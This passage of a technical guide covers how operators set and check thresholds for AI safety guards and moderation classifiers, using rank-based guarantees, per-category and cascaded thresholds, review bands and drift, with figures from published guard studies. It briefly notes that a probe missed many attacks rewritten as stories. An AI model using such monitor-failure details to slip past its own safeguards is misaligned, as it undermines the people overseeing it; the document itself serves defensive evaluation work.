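For $p = 0.1\%$, this gives $n = 2{,}995$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut known in drug safety as the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at $3/n$. So about 3,000 harmless texts with no flags show that the rate is below 0.1%. One false alarm raises the number needed to about 4,700.

A guard that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts. An operator who expects a guard to be close to the limit should plan for a much larger sample.

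*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast prompt filter, reports that lowering its threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 introduces "zero false positives". The claim is based on 2,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, where the highest score was 0.027. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million harmless texts. The rate could be higher on real traffic if more of the harmless prompts look harmful. The 99th percentile of the scores was 0.0087, so an operator with a 1% false-alarm budget could set the threshold far below 0.03.

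### Guarantees from counting ranks

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn ranks in a calibration set into guarantees. For a false-alarm budget, the conformal rule compares a new text's score $s$ with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ harmless calibration texts:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The guard flags the text if $p$ is no higher than the budget. Here $p$ measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless text, not the probability that the text is harmful. With 1,000 calibration texts and a budget of 1%, the guard flags the text if it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

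The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes a new harmless text from the 1,000 calibration texts. The new text is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when all the texts are ranked together, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower this chance, because the rule ranks the new text below any calibration text it ties with.

This is almost the procedure from the start of the section, but it also specifies which threshold to use when several flag the same calibration texts, which matters in small samples. Any threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores flags the same ten texts. Software that picks the lowest threshold within the budget sets it just above the eleventh score, where the false-positive rate averages 1.1%. With 100 calibration texts, the same choice gives an average of 2%, twice the budget.

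The conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In 46% of calibration sets of 1,000 examples, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives a true false-alarm rate above 1%. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an unlucky set keeps exceeding the budget for as long as the threshold is in use.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a stricter rule. The true rate exceeds the budget $\alpha$ only if fewer than $m$ of the calibration texts fall in the top share $\alpha$ of all harmless texts. The probability of this is

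$$P(\text{rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The operator chooses the largest $m$ that keeps this probability below, say, 5%. With 1,000 texts and a budget of 1%, that is $m = 5$, so the threshold moves up from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. For this budget, the operator needs at least 299 texts, and with exactly 299 the threshold is the highest score.

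Tong and colleagues tested the rule on the same two bell curves as the running example, with about 500 harmless points per dataset and a budget of 5%. Taking the lowest threshold that met the budget on the data gave a true false-alarm rate above 5% in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets, and cross-validation did no better. Their rule kept the true rate within the budget in at least 95% of the datasets.

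The table compares the two guarantees in the running example with a budget of 1%:

| Harmless texts | Threshold, average guarantee | 95% range of the true rate | Typical recall | Threshold, 95% confidence | Typical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3rd-highest score | 0.2% to 2.4% | 0.36 | Highest score | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.37 | 5th-highest | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.37 | 84th-highest | 0.35 |

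With 300 harmless texts, the stricter guarantee lowers recall by almost half, but with 10,000 it lowers it very little. An operator who can cheaply collect more texts should do so before choosing a guarantee.

Some high-probability bounds are too loose to be useful for small budgets. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one that adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the target rate, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 texts and $\delta = 5\%$, this adds 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold aimed at 1% is only guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 5.3%. Counting ranks gives an upper limit of 1.7% for the same threshold.

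The rule from Tong and colleagues also assumes that the operator fixes the budget before looking at the data. An operator who wants to compare many thresholds before choosing a budget needs a bound that covers all of them at once, and Bates and colleagues provide several. With 1,000 texts, a budget of 1% and 90% confidence, one of these bounds puts the lowest allowed threshold at the fourth-highest score, compared with the sixth-highest when the budget is fixed in advance.

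Both guarantees require the calibration texts and the harmless texts in deployment to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same traffic satisfy this. A thousand messages from twenty users may not, because messages from the same user resemble each other, which makes the effective sample size smaller than a thousand. Changing the guard invalidates the ranks, so the operator has to score the calibration texts again. A later section covers changes in traffic.

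### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the average guarantee on three filters for phishing and spam. One was a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The other two were general language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asked for the probability that an email was phishing.

Each filter had a false-alarm budget of 1%, and its threshold was set by two methods. The usual method used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal method used another 2,000 legitimate emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 malicious emails.

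| Filter | Distinct scores | Usual threshold: recall | False-positive rate | Conformal threshold: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.996 | 0.8% | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.938 | 4.0% | 0.875 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.887 | 1.5% | 0.564 | 0.1% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the false-alarm budget, while the usual threshold exceeded it for both language models. Temperature scaling before setting the usual threshold changed none of the results.

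Tied scores are a likelier cause of Claude's overshoot than bad luck with the validation sample. The overshoot is too large to be bad luck, because a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, and the budget allowed only 17. If the 1% cut-off falls on a score that many emails share, flagging all of them breaks the budget. The conformal rule avoids this by counting the whole tied group and moving up to the next score if the group is too big. A simple check of the share flagged, ties included, might have worked as well. A difference between the validation and test emails could also have contributed to the overshoot.

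For BERT, whose scores have few ties, both thresholds met the budget. Bista and colleagues calculate that the conformal threshold would produce 25 fewer false alarms per 10,000 emails than the other if 2% of emails were phishing. It does so because it is slightly stricter, and an operator could also get a stricter threshold by choosing a smaller budget.

Conformal ranks can't add resolution to coarse scores. With GPT-4o's scores, the false-positive rate could be set to 0.1% or 1.5% but nothing in between, so staying within the budget reduced recall by a third. Averaging three randomised runs for each email produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 0.732, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 0.800, but 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to justify to a user whose message the guard had blocked.

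Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. In their repeated draws for BERT, the standard deviation of the false-positive rate was 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.2 with 1,000. The second figure is probably a little low, because all the draws came from the same 2,000 emails.

### Budgets for whole responses

If a guard checks a response repeatedly as it appears, a budget for each check would allow far too many interruptions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the budget for the whole response instead. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold, and a safe response counts as a false alarm if this happens at any step. With $k$ false alarms among $n$ safe calibration responses, a threshold is acceptable if

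$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \text{budget}$$

This applies the conformal rule to each response's most alarming score. It guarantees the average rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a high-probability version that replaces the left side with an upper confidence limit.

On two datasets of harmful content, false alarms stayed within the budget. Recall depended on the scores. It was close to 1 with a classifier trained to judge unfinished responses, but stayed below 0.8 with Llama Guard on multi-turn conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. On maths problems, where the monitor looked for wrong answers, it raised its correct alarms about halfway through the answer, earlier than a more elaborate method based on sequential hypothesis tests, although that method often caught more errors.

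Schirmer and colleagues list budgets from 5% to 50% for one of their experiments. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a 1% budget, which needs more calibration data and depends on the most extreme scores.

### Other rules compared

Operators and researchers also use rules that don't start from a false-alarm budget. The table applies four of them to the running example's calibrated head at 1% prevalence. The last column shows how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for the cost rule to choose the same threshold.

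| Rule | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1% | 0.125 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 7 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 0.006 | 0.90 | 24% | 170 |
| Youden's index | 0.01 | 0.84 | 16% | 99 |
| Lowest of 100 harmful scores | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 68% | 1,800 |
| Best F1 with a 1% cap | 0.161 | 0.32 | 0.7% | 5 |

#### A recall floor

A recall floor limits the share of harmful texts that the guard may miss. The operator collects harmful texts and chooses the highest threshold at which the guard still catches the required share, so it raises as few false alarms as the floor permits. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same guarantees apply when harmful examples replace harmless ones. To guarantee 90% recall with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 29 harmful texts, and with only 29 the threshold has to be their lowest score.

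*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a recall floor to a guard that produces no score, a general language model that follows a written instruction to allow or block inputs. The method varies the instruction instead of a threshold. Among instructions with a certified miss rate below the limit, it looks for the one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs.

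A recall floor suits severe harms, but it doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak head can flag too many harmless texts to be usable. Exchangeability is also harder to justify for a recall floor than for a false-alarm budget. An operator can sample harmless texts from yesterday's traffic, but collections of harmful texts tend to contain known attacks, and attackers look for new ones.

#### Youden's index

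Youden's index is recall minus the false-positive rate, and the rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes it. In the running example, that threshold is where the two bell curves cross, whatever the prevalence. On a calibrated head, the threshold always equals the prevalence.

Youden's J gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that it counts one miss as equal to one false alarm only at a prevalence of 50%. At a prevalence of $\pi$, it counts a miss as $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm, which is 99 times at 1% prevalence and 999 times at 0.1%, even if the harm is equally serious in both cases. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer doctor would value a missed tumour differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in one group.

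Smits doesn't reject the index completely, since it can make sense for screening for a rare disease if a positive result only leads to a visit to a doctor. The same applies to a guard whose flags only trigger a quick second check. Wrongly blocking 16% of harmless texts would be intolerable for a guard that blocks texts outright.

#### The lowest score among known harmful texts

Setting the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text gives perfect recall on those texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compare this rule with Youden's index on three guards that they trained themselves, each with a single sigmoid output. They set both thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

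| Guard | Youden threshold | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Lowest harmful score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |

For BERT, lowering the threshold to catch the last 14 harmful texts added 53 false alarms. Kezins and colleagues describe the lower threshold as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data, but that guarantee doesn't cover other texts. In a larger set of 10,000 harmful texts, they found some that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold in the table. By the rule of three, catching all of 100 harmful texts shows only that the guard misses less than about 3% of similar ones.

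This rule gets worse with more data because a larger collection is likely to contain a lower score, so the threshold falls. In the running example, the typical false-positive rate rises from 68% with 100 harmful texts to 88% with 1,000. One mislabelled text can also set the threshold for the whole guard. A recall floor, such as 97%, avoids both problems because it allows a few misses.

#### The best F1 under a false-positive cap

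In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own prompt-injection detector at the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They use this single threshold on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 texts in total, which is fairer than tuning a separate threshold for each benchmark.

The cap lowered the false-positive rate from 4.2% to 1.0% and recall from 98.9% to 95.4%. F1 fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, so F1 alone would have given little reason to prefer either threshold. In a separate step without the cap, the best thresholds on five splits of the data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. These results suggest that F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds, although Goehausen and Sousa call the thresholds tightly clustered.

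The chosen threshold meets the 1% false-alarm budget on the pooled data, but not on every source. The detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive flagging, and 1.4% of the harmless prompts from WildGuard. An operator whose traffic resembles NotInject would have a false-alarm rate nearly three times the budget.

The mixed rule also behaves differently when harm is rare. About 73% of the texts in these benchmarks are attacks, so F1 peaks at a low threshold, and the cap sets the threshold just as a plain 1% budget would. In the running example at 1% prevalence, F1 peaks at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, so the cap has no effect. The guard then catches 32% of harmful texts instead of the 37% it would catch using the full 1% budget. At 0.1% prevalence, the mixed rule would catch only 13%. An operator who can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate should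 leave F1 out of the rule and use the whole budget.

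## Separate thresholds for categories, stages and actions

A deployed guard often has more than one threshold. Its operator may set different thresholds for each harm category, for prompts and responses, and for each action, such as blocking a text or sending it to a reviewer. Some systems also run two guards in sequence, each with its own threshold.

### A threshold for each category

An operator may want to catch nearly every request about chemical weapons but accept more misses on legal advice, where false alarms would affect many ordinary users. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes this approach for a prompt guard that covers 29 harm categories and, like Llama Guard, writes its verdict in words. Astroware calibrates a threshold for each label on held-out data, favouring recall for high-risk harms and few false alarms for categories with many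 legitimate uses.

The smaller of the two released models, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, instead uses a single threshold of 0.65 on the probability of "unsafe" for every category, according to its model card. The sample code does the same. The separate thresholds may exist only on Astroware's own server.

The card also shows how differently one threshold can work across languages:

| Language group | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts missed |
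|---|---|---|
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

A harmless prompt in Hindi or Tamil is about three times as likely to trigger a false alarm as one in English. A higher threshold for Indic languages would reduce false alarms but increase missed harm, which is already more common in those languages than in English. No threshold can bring both error rates down to the English level, so the model also needs to get better at scoring harmful prompts in these languages above harmless ones.

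Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, publish a much longer list of thresholds. PGuard is Alibaba's guard for chat models. It reads the chat model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt or writes a response. It has 29 categories, and each has its own threshold for prompts and for responses, with separate values for text alone and for text with images. That makes 116 thresholds for one guard. Here are some of them for one of the twelve versions:

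| Category | Prompt, text | Prompt, with image | Response, text | Response, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crimes | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Dangerous weapons | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Threats and intimidation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Personal safety, including self-harm | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Abuse of minors | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Lin, Wu and colleagues calibrated these thresholds on validation data, so they mostly reflect how high each category's scores tend to run, not how serious the harm is. For text prompts, for example, the threshold for abuse of minors is six times the one for threats. Thresholds also differ between versions of the guard. The one for drug crimes in text prompts ranges from 0.25 to 0.85 across the twelve versions, so an operator who upgrades can't keep the old values.

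Some of the variation is probably noise, since few validation sets have enough examples to estimate 116 thresholds precisely. The search also seems to have had a lower limit of 0.10, because 24 of the 29 thresholds for prompts with images in the version above are exactly 0.10, and no threshold for any version is lower. The best values for those categories may be below 0.10.

PGuard uses softmax within groups of categories instead of independent sigmoids, so a response about laundering drug money might score 0.5 for both drug crimes and economic crimes. Neither category would flag it, because the thresholds for text responses in this version are 0.96 for drug crimes and 0.65 for economic crimes. The problem of choosing a threshold for each category is otherwise the same.

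### What hosted services let an operator set

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a free service that checks text and images for 13 categories of harm. For each input, the service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't.

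The response doesn't include the thresholds behind those flags. Developers in an OpenAI forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, ask how to choose their own, and one asks OpenAI to return its thresholds along with the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than automatic decisions to block. It also warns that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

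A score of 0 can also mean that the service didn't check a category. Several categories, including sexual content involving minors, cover only text. The service gives them a score of 0 when the input is only an image, so no threshold on those scores can catch harm in the image.

Separate thresholds make sense because the model ranks content more accurately in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, measured at the model's release in 2024. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Differences in prevalence may explain part of that range.

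Software between the operator and the service can add another threshold. Mozilla.ai's wrapper, documented on its *OpenAI Moderation* page, rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5. Raising the 0.5 can reduce the false alarms that the wrapper adds, but the wrapper will still reject every text that OpenAI flags.

Microsoft's Azure service grades text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), using severity levels instead of continuous scores. The levels are safe, low, medium and high, and Microsoft's *Public Preview* announcement gives the scale as 0, 2, 4 and 6. For each category, the operator chooses the lowest level that the filter should flag or switches the filter off. The default for text models in the Microsoft model catalogue is medium.

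The names of the settings are easy to misread. The "low" setting is the strictest because it flags everything from low severity upwards, but the Microsoft documentation labels it the least restrictive. Operators should choose a setting by the description of what it flags.

Severity differs from probability, because a text can be certainly mild or possibly severe. Azure operators choose only how severe a text must be to be flagged, while Microsoft sets the confidence required to assign a severity level. LionGuard 2 outputs separate probabilities for two severity levels, so for most categories an operator can set both the severity and the probability required.

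A stricter severity setting can also change whom the filter affects. In one of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content, a person describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. The strictest self-harm setting will flag people who are asking for help, and if a flag blocks the message, that could do more harm than a miss.

### Allow, review or block

Two thresholds on the same score create three bands. The guard allows texts below the lower threshold, blocks texts at or above the upper one, and sends those in between to a reviewer. The number of texts reviewers can read limits the width of the middle band.

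Suppose the running example's calibrated head screens 100,000 texts a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The guard blocks every text that scores at least 0.5, which means 97 harmful texts and 48 harmless ones. Five reviewers can each read 200 texts a day, so the middle band can hold 1,000 texts. (The staffing figures are invented.) The operator can set the lower threshold without labels by sorting a typical day's scores from highest to lowest and taking the 1,145th, which covers the 145 blocked texts and the 1,000 to review. That score is about 0.143.

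The table shows the result for different numbers of reviews, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes:

| Reviews per day | Lower threshold | Harmful texts stopped | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 97 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 343 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 0.086 | 453 | 45% |
| 24,100 | 0.006 | 900 | 90% |

Reviewers find 246 harmful texts in the first thousand reviews and only 110 in the second thousand. Reaching 90% recall this way would take about 120 reviewers, so improving the classifier head would be cheaper.

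Real reviewers make mistakes. If they catch 90% of the harmful texts in a band of 1,000 and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones, the system stops 318 harmful texts instead of 343 and wrongly blocks 86 harmless ones instead of 48.

If the guard blocked nothing automatically and reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, they would stop 321 harmful texts and no harmless ones. Automatic blocking at a threshold of 0.5 frees enough reviewer time to stop 22 more harmful texts, but it also blocks 48 harmless ones.

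The best position for the band depends on the costs of the two errors. Reviewing a text that the guard would otherwise allow saves $p\,c_{FN}$ on average, where $p$ is its probability of harm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Reviewing a text that the guard would otherwise block saves $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. If reviewers are fully occupied, a review at either edge of the band should save the same amount:

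$$t_{\text{low}}\,c_{FN} = (1 - t_{\text{high}})\,c_{FP}$$

With thresholds of 0.143 and 0.5, this holds if a miss is 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the same 1,000 reviews should go to texts that score between about 0.05 and 0.06, and the guard should block everything above that. About 95% of the texts in this band are harmless, so reviewers would mostly release texts that the guard would otherwise have blocked. The band should be around the threshold from the cost rule, because that is where the guard's decision is least certain to be the better one.

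### Two guards in sequence

Another guard can replace the reviewer. A first guard that takes little compute screens everything at a low threshold, a second guard that takes more compute checks only what the first one flags, and the system blocks a text only if both flag it. The first guard can raise many false alarms because its flags alone don't block anything.

Let $R_1$ and $F_1$ be the first guard's recall and false-positive rate. Let $R_{2|1}$ and $F_{2|1}$ be the second guard's rates on the texts that the first one flags. The rates for the whole system are then

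$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1}, \qquad F = F_1 \times F_{2|1}$$

These formulas are exact. The last factors can be replaced with the second guard's ordinary rates, $R_2$ and $F_2$, only if the two guards make their errors independently. In practice, the second guard is more likely to flag a harmless text if the first guard has flagged it.

Take two guards whose signals follow bell curves as in the running example, but which separate the classes better. Harmful texts average 3 on the first guard's signal and 4 on the second's. The first guard's threshold gives a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the second's gives 95% and 1%. The table shows the combined rates for different correlations between the signals within each class:

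| Correlation | Combined recall | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.52% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 95% | 1.00% |

The product formula gives the top row. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula's recall is almost right, but the true false-positive rate is five times what it predicts. At 0.9, the pair performs almost like the second guard alone. Using both still saves money, because the second guard processes only about a tenth of the traffic when harm is rare.

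The system's recall cannot exceed the first guard's, because the second guard receives only the texts that the first one flags. An operator should set the first threshold for high recall and then check how much traffic it escalates. They should set the second threshold using harmless texts that have gone through both guards, so that the measured false-positive rate already includes the correlation between the guards.

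Lin, Wu and colleagues tested PGuard in sequence with YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that writes out its reasoning. They measured how many responses the guards blocked on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and how many harmful responses they caught in a set of jailbreak attempts:

| | PGuard alone | YuFeng-XGuard alone | Product formula | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca responses blocked | 0.215% | 0.144% | 0.0003% | 0.056% |
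| Harmful responses caught | 86% | 86% | 75% | 86% |

The sequence blocked 16 Alpaca responses, while the product formula predicts about 0.1. The sequence still blocked only a quarter as many responses as PGuard alone, and YuFeng-XGuard had to run on only about one response in 465. Some of the 16 may have been harmful, in which case both guards flagged them correctly and their errors are less correlated than they appear.

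The recall result rests on very little data. The percentages fit a test with 22 harmful responses, of which each guard caught 19. Recall didn't fall when both guards had to agree, so they missed the same three.

### Error rates from Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe on the chat model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and use a larger language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify cases in the middle band.

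Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Gemini can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms, because those prompts aren't sent to it.

The false-positive rates depended heavily on the kind of harmless prompt. The table shows them for the probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each working alone:

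| Harmless test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Coding prompts with a very long context | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

These rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, not from the system in use. At the same threshold, the probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

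Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which one percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as one point of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, how bad a single miss is relative to a single false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would make a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

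Their results also suggest a reason to treat long inputs separately. One of the probes they rejected had a false-positive rate of 1.1% on short coding prompts and 82.1% on very long ones at the same threshold. That probe uses the highest values from anywhere in the prompt, and the long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a high value was far more likely to occur by accident. An operator could set a higher threshold for long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its values.

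### Refusal rates from Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their final system, a probe reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two logits:

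$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Averaging uses more information than requiring both guards to flag, because a very high score from one can make up for a middling score from the other. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of a second external classifier. Averaging the larger classifier's scores with the probe's caught more attacks than averaging them with the second classifier's. An operator choosing a second guard may therefore gain more from one that works differently from the first than from one that is slightly more accurate.

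The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in a hundred would have led to a refusal.

The 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false-positive rate, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful. But because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate could hardly be above 0.05% even if every refusal was a mistake. The figure gives no information about recall on real traffic.

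Cunningham and colleagues give the refusal rate on production traffic for four systems:

| System | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 0.050% |

The thresholds of the first two systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the third system's larger classifier was set to flag 0.1% when used alone. All three systems refused less than 0.1% of Anthropic's own traffic, but their rates differed. A public dataset can therefore give a reasonable first threshold, but the operator still has to measure the rate on real traffic. The third system's small classifier was set to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and at that threshold it escalated about 10% of traffic.

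Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first version of these guards. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% is measured per query. The older design, rebuilt for the newer study, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% must therefore come from something other than the two-stage design, such as different thresholds, training or ways of counting.

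## When a threshold stops holding after deployment

A threshold keeps its recall and false-positive rate only while similar texts keep getting similar scores. After deployment, harmful texts can become rarer, ordinary users can start writing about different topics, and someone can replace the scoring model. These changes affect different measures, and an operator can detect some of them without labelling new texts.

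### What each change does

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the threshold in the running example is a signal of 2.33, and 1% of the traffic is harmful. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time while keeping that threshold fixed.

| Change | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1.0% | 27% | 0.92 |
| Prevalence falls to 0.1% | 0.37 | 1.0% | 4% | 0.92 |
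| Harmless texts measure 0.5 higher | 0.37 | 3.4% | 10% | 0.86 |
| New model: all texts measure 0.5 higher | 0.57 | 3.4% | 14% | 0.92 |
| New model: all texts measure 0.5 lower | 0.20 | 0.2% | 47% | 0.92 |
| New model: all signals 25% larger | 0.56 | 3.1% | 15% | 0.92 |

When prevalence falls and nothing else changes, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same but precision falls. A threshold set from a false-alarm budget still meets the budget. A threshold set by the cost rule or by maximizing F1 is no longer correct, and the prevalence correction described earlier gives the new value.

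The third row could describe a chatbot after many security engineers start using it to ask harmless questions about malware. The false-positive rate more than triples, but the guard catches as much harm as before.

A new model changes the scores of harmful and harmless texts together, so recall and the false-positive rate tend to move in the same direction. The texts stay in the same order in the last three rows, so ROC-AUC doesn't change.

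Harmful texts can also change while harmless ones don't, for example when drug dealers adopt new slang. Recall then falls but the false-positive rate stays the same, so tests on harmless texts won't show the drop.

Operators need no labels to track the share of traffic that the guard flags, but a rise in that share can have different causes. In the third row it rises from 1.4% to 3.7%, and it would also reach 3.7% if prevalence rose to 7.5% and nothing else changed. Reading 20 flagged texts would usually distinguish the two cases, because about 2 would be harmful in the first and about 15 in the second.

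### From curated prompts to real users

The most common change in harmless traffic happens on the first day, when a guard with a threshold from a tidy dataset meets real users. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for the jailbreak detectors discussed earlier. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat:

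| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak attempt made little difference.

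A threshold set on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance would rarely produce a false-positive rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceed that. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's thresholds on equally small samples from ToxicChat, and these gave a lower false-positive rate than the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

MTK and the linear probe exceeded the false-positive budget partly because they were built with other Dolly prompts as harmless examples. New Dolly prompts resemble those examples and score low, so a threshold calibrated on them is too low for prompts from other sources. The perplexity detector uses no such examples and still exceeded the budget on all four models, so curated instructions must also differ from real prompts in more general ways.

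Correcting the threshold lowers recall. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with one from ToxicChat. Much of the higher figure came from flagging far more than the budget allowed. Thresholds transferred more reliably, though not perfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, so a public collection of real conversations is a better starting point than a curated one.

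Guards for images and text have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% target gave about 6% on the same benchmark's test set but 16.2% to 17.4% on a different benchmark. Better probability estimates did not keep the rate at its target. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that thresholds carried from one dataset to another missed their false-positive target in 20 of 32 configurations, with false-positive rates as high as 79%. Resetting the thresholds on harmless examples from the new dataset met the study's criterion in every configuration.

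### Robot instructions and a sample of 71

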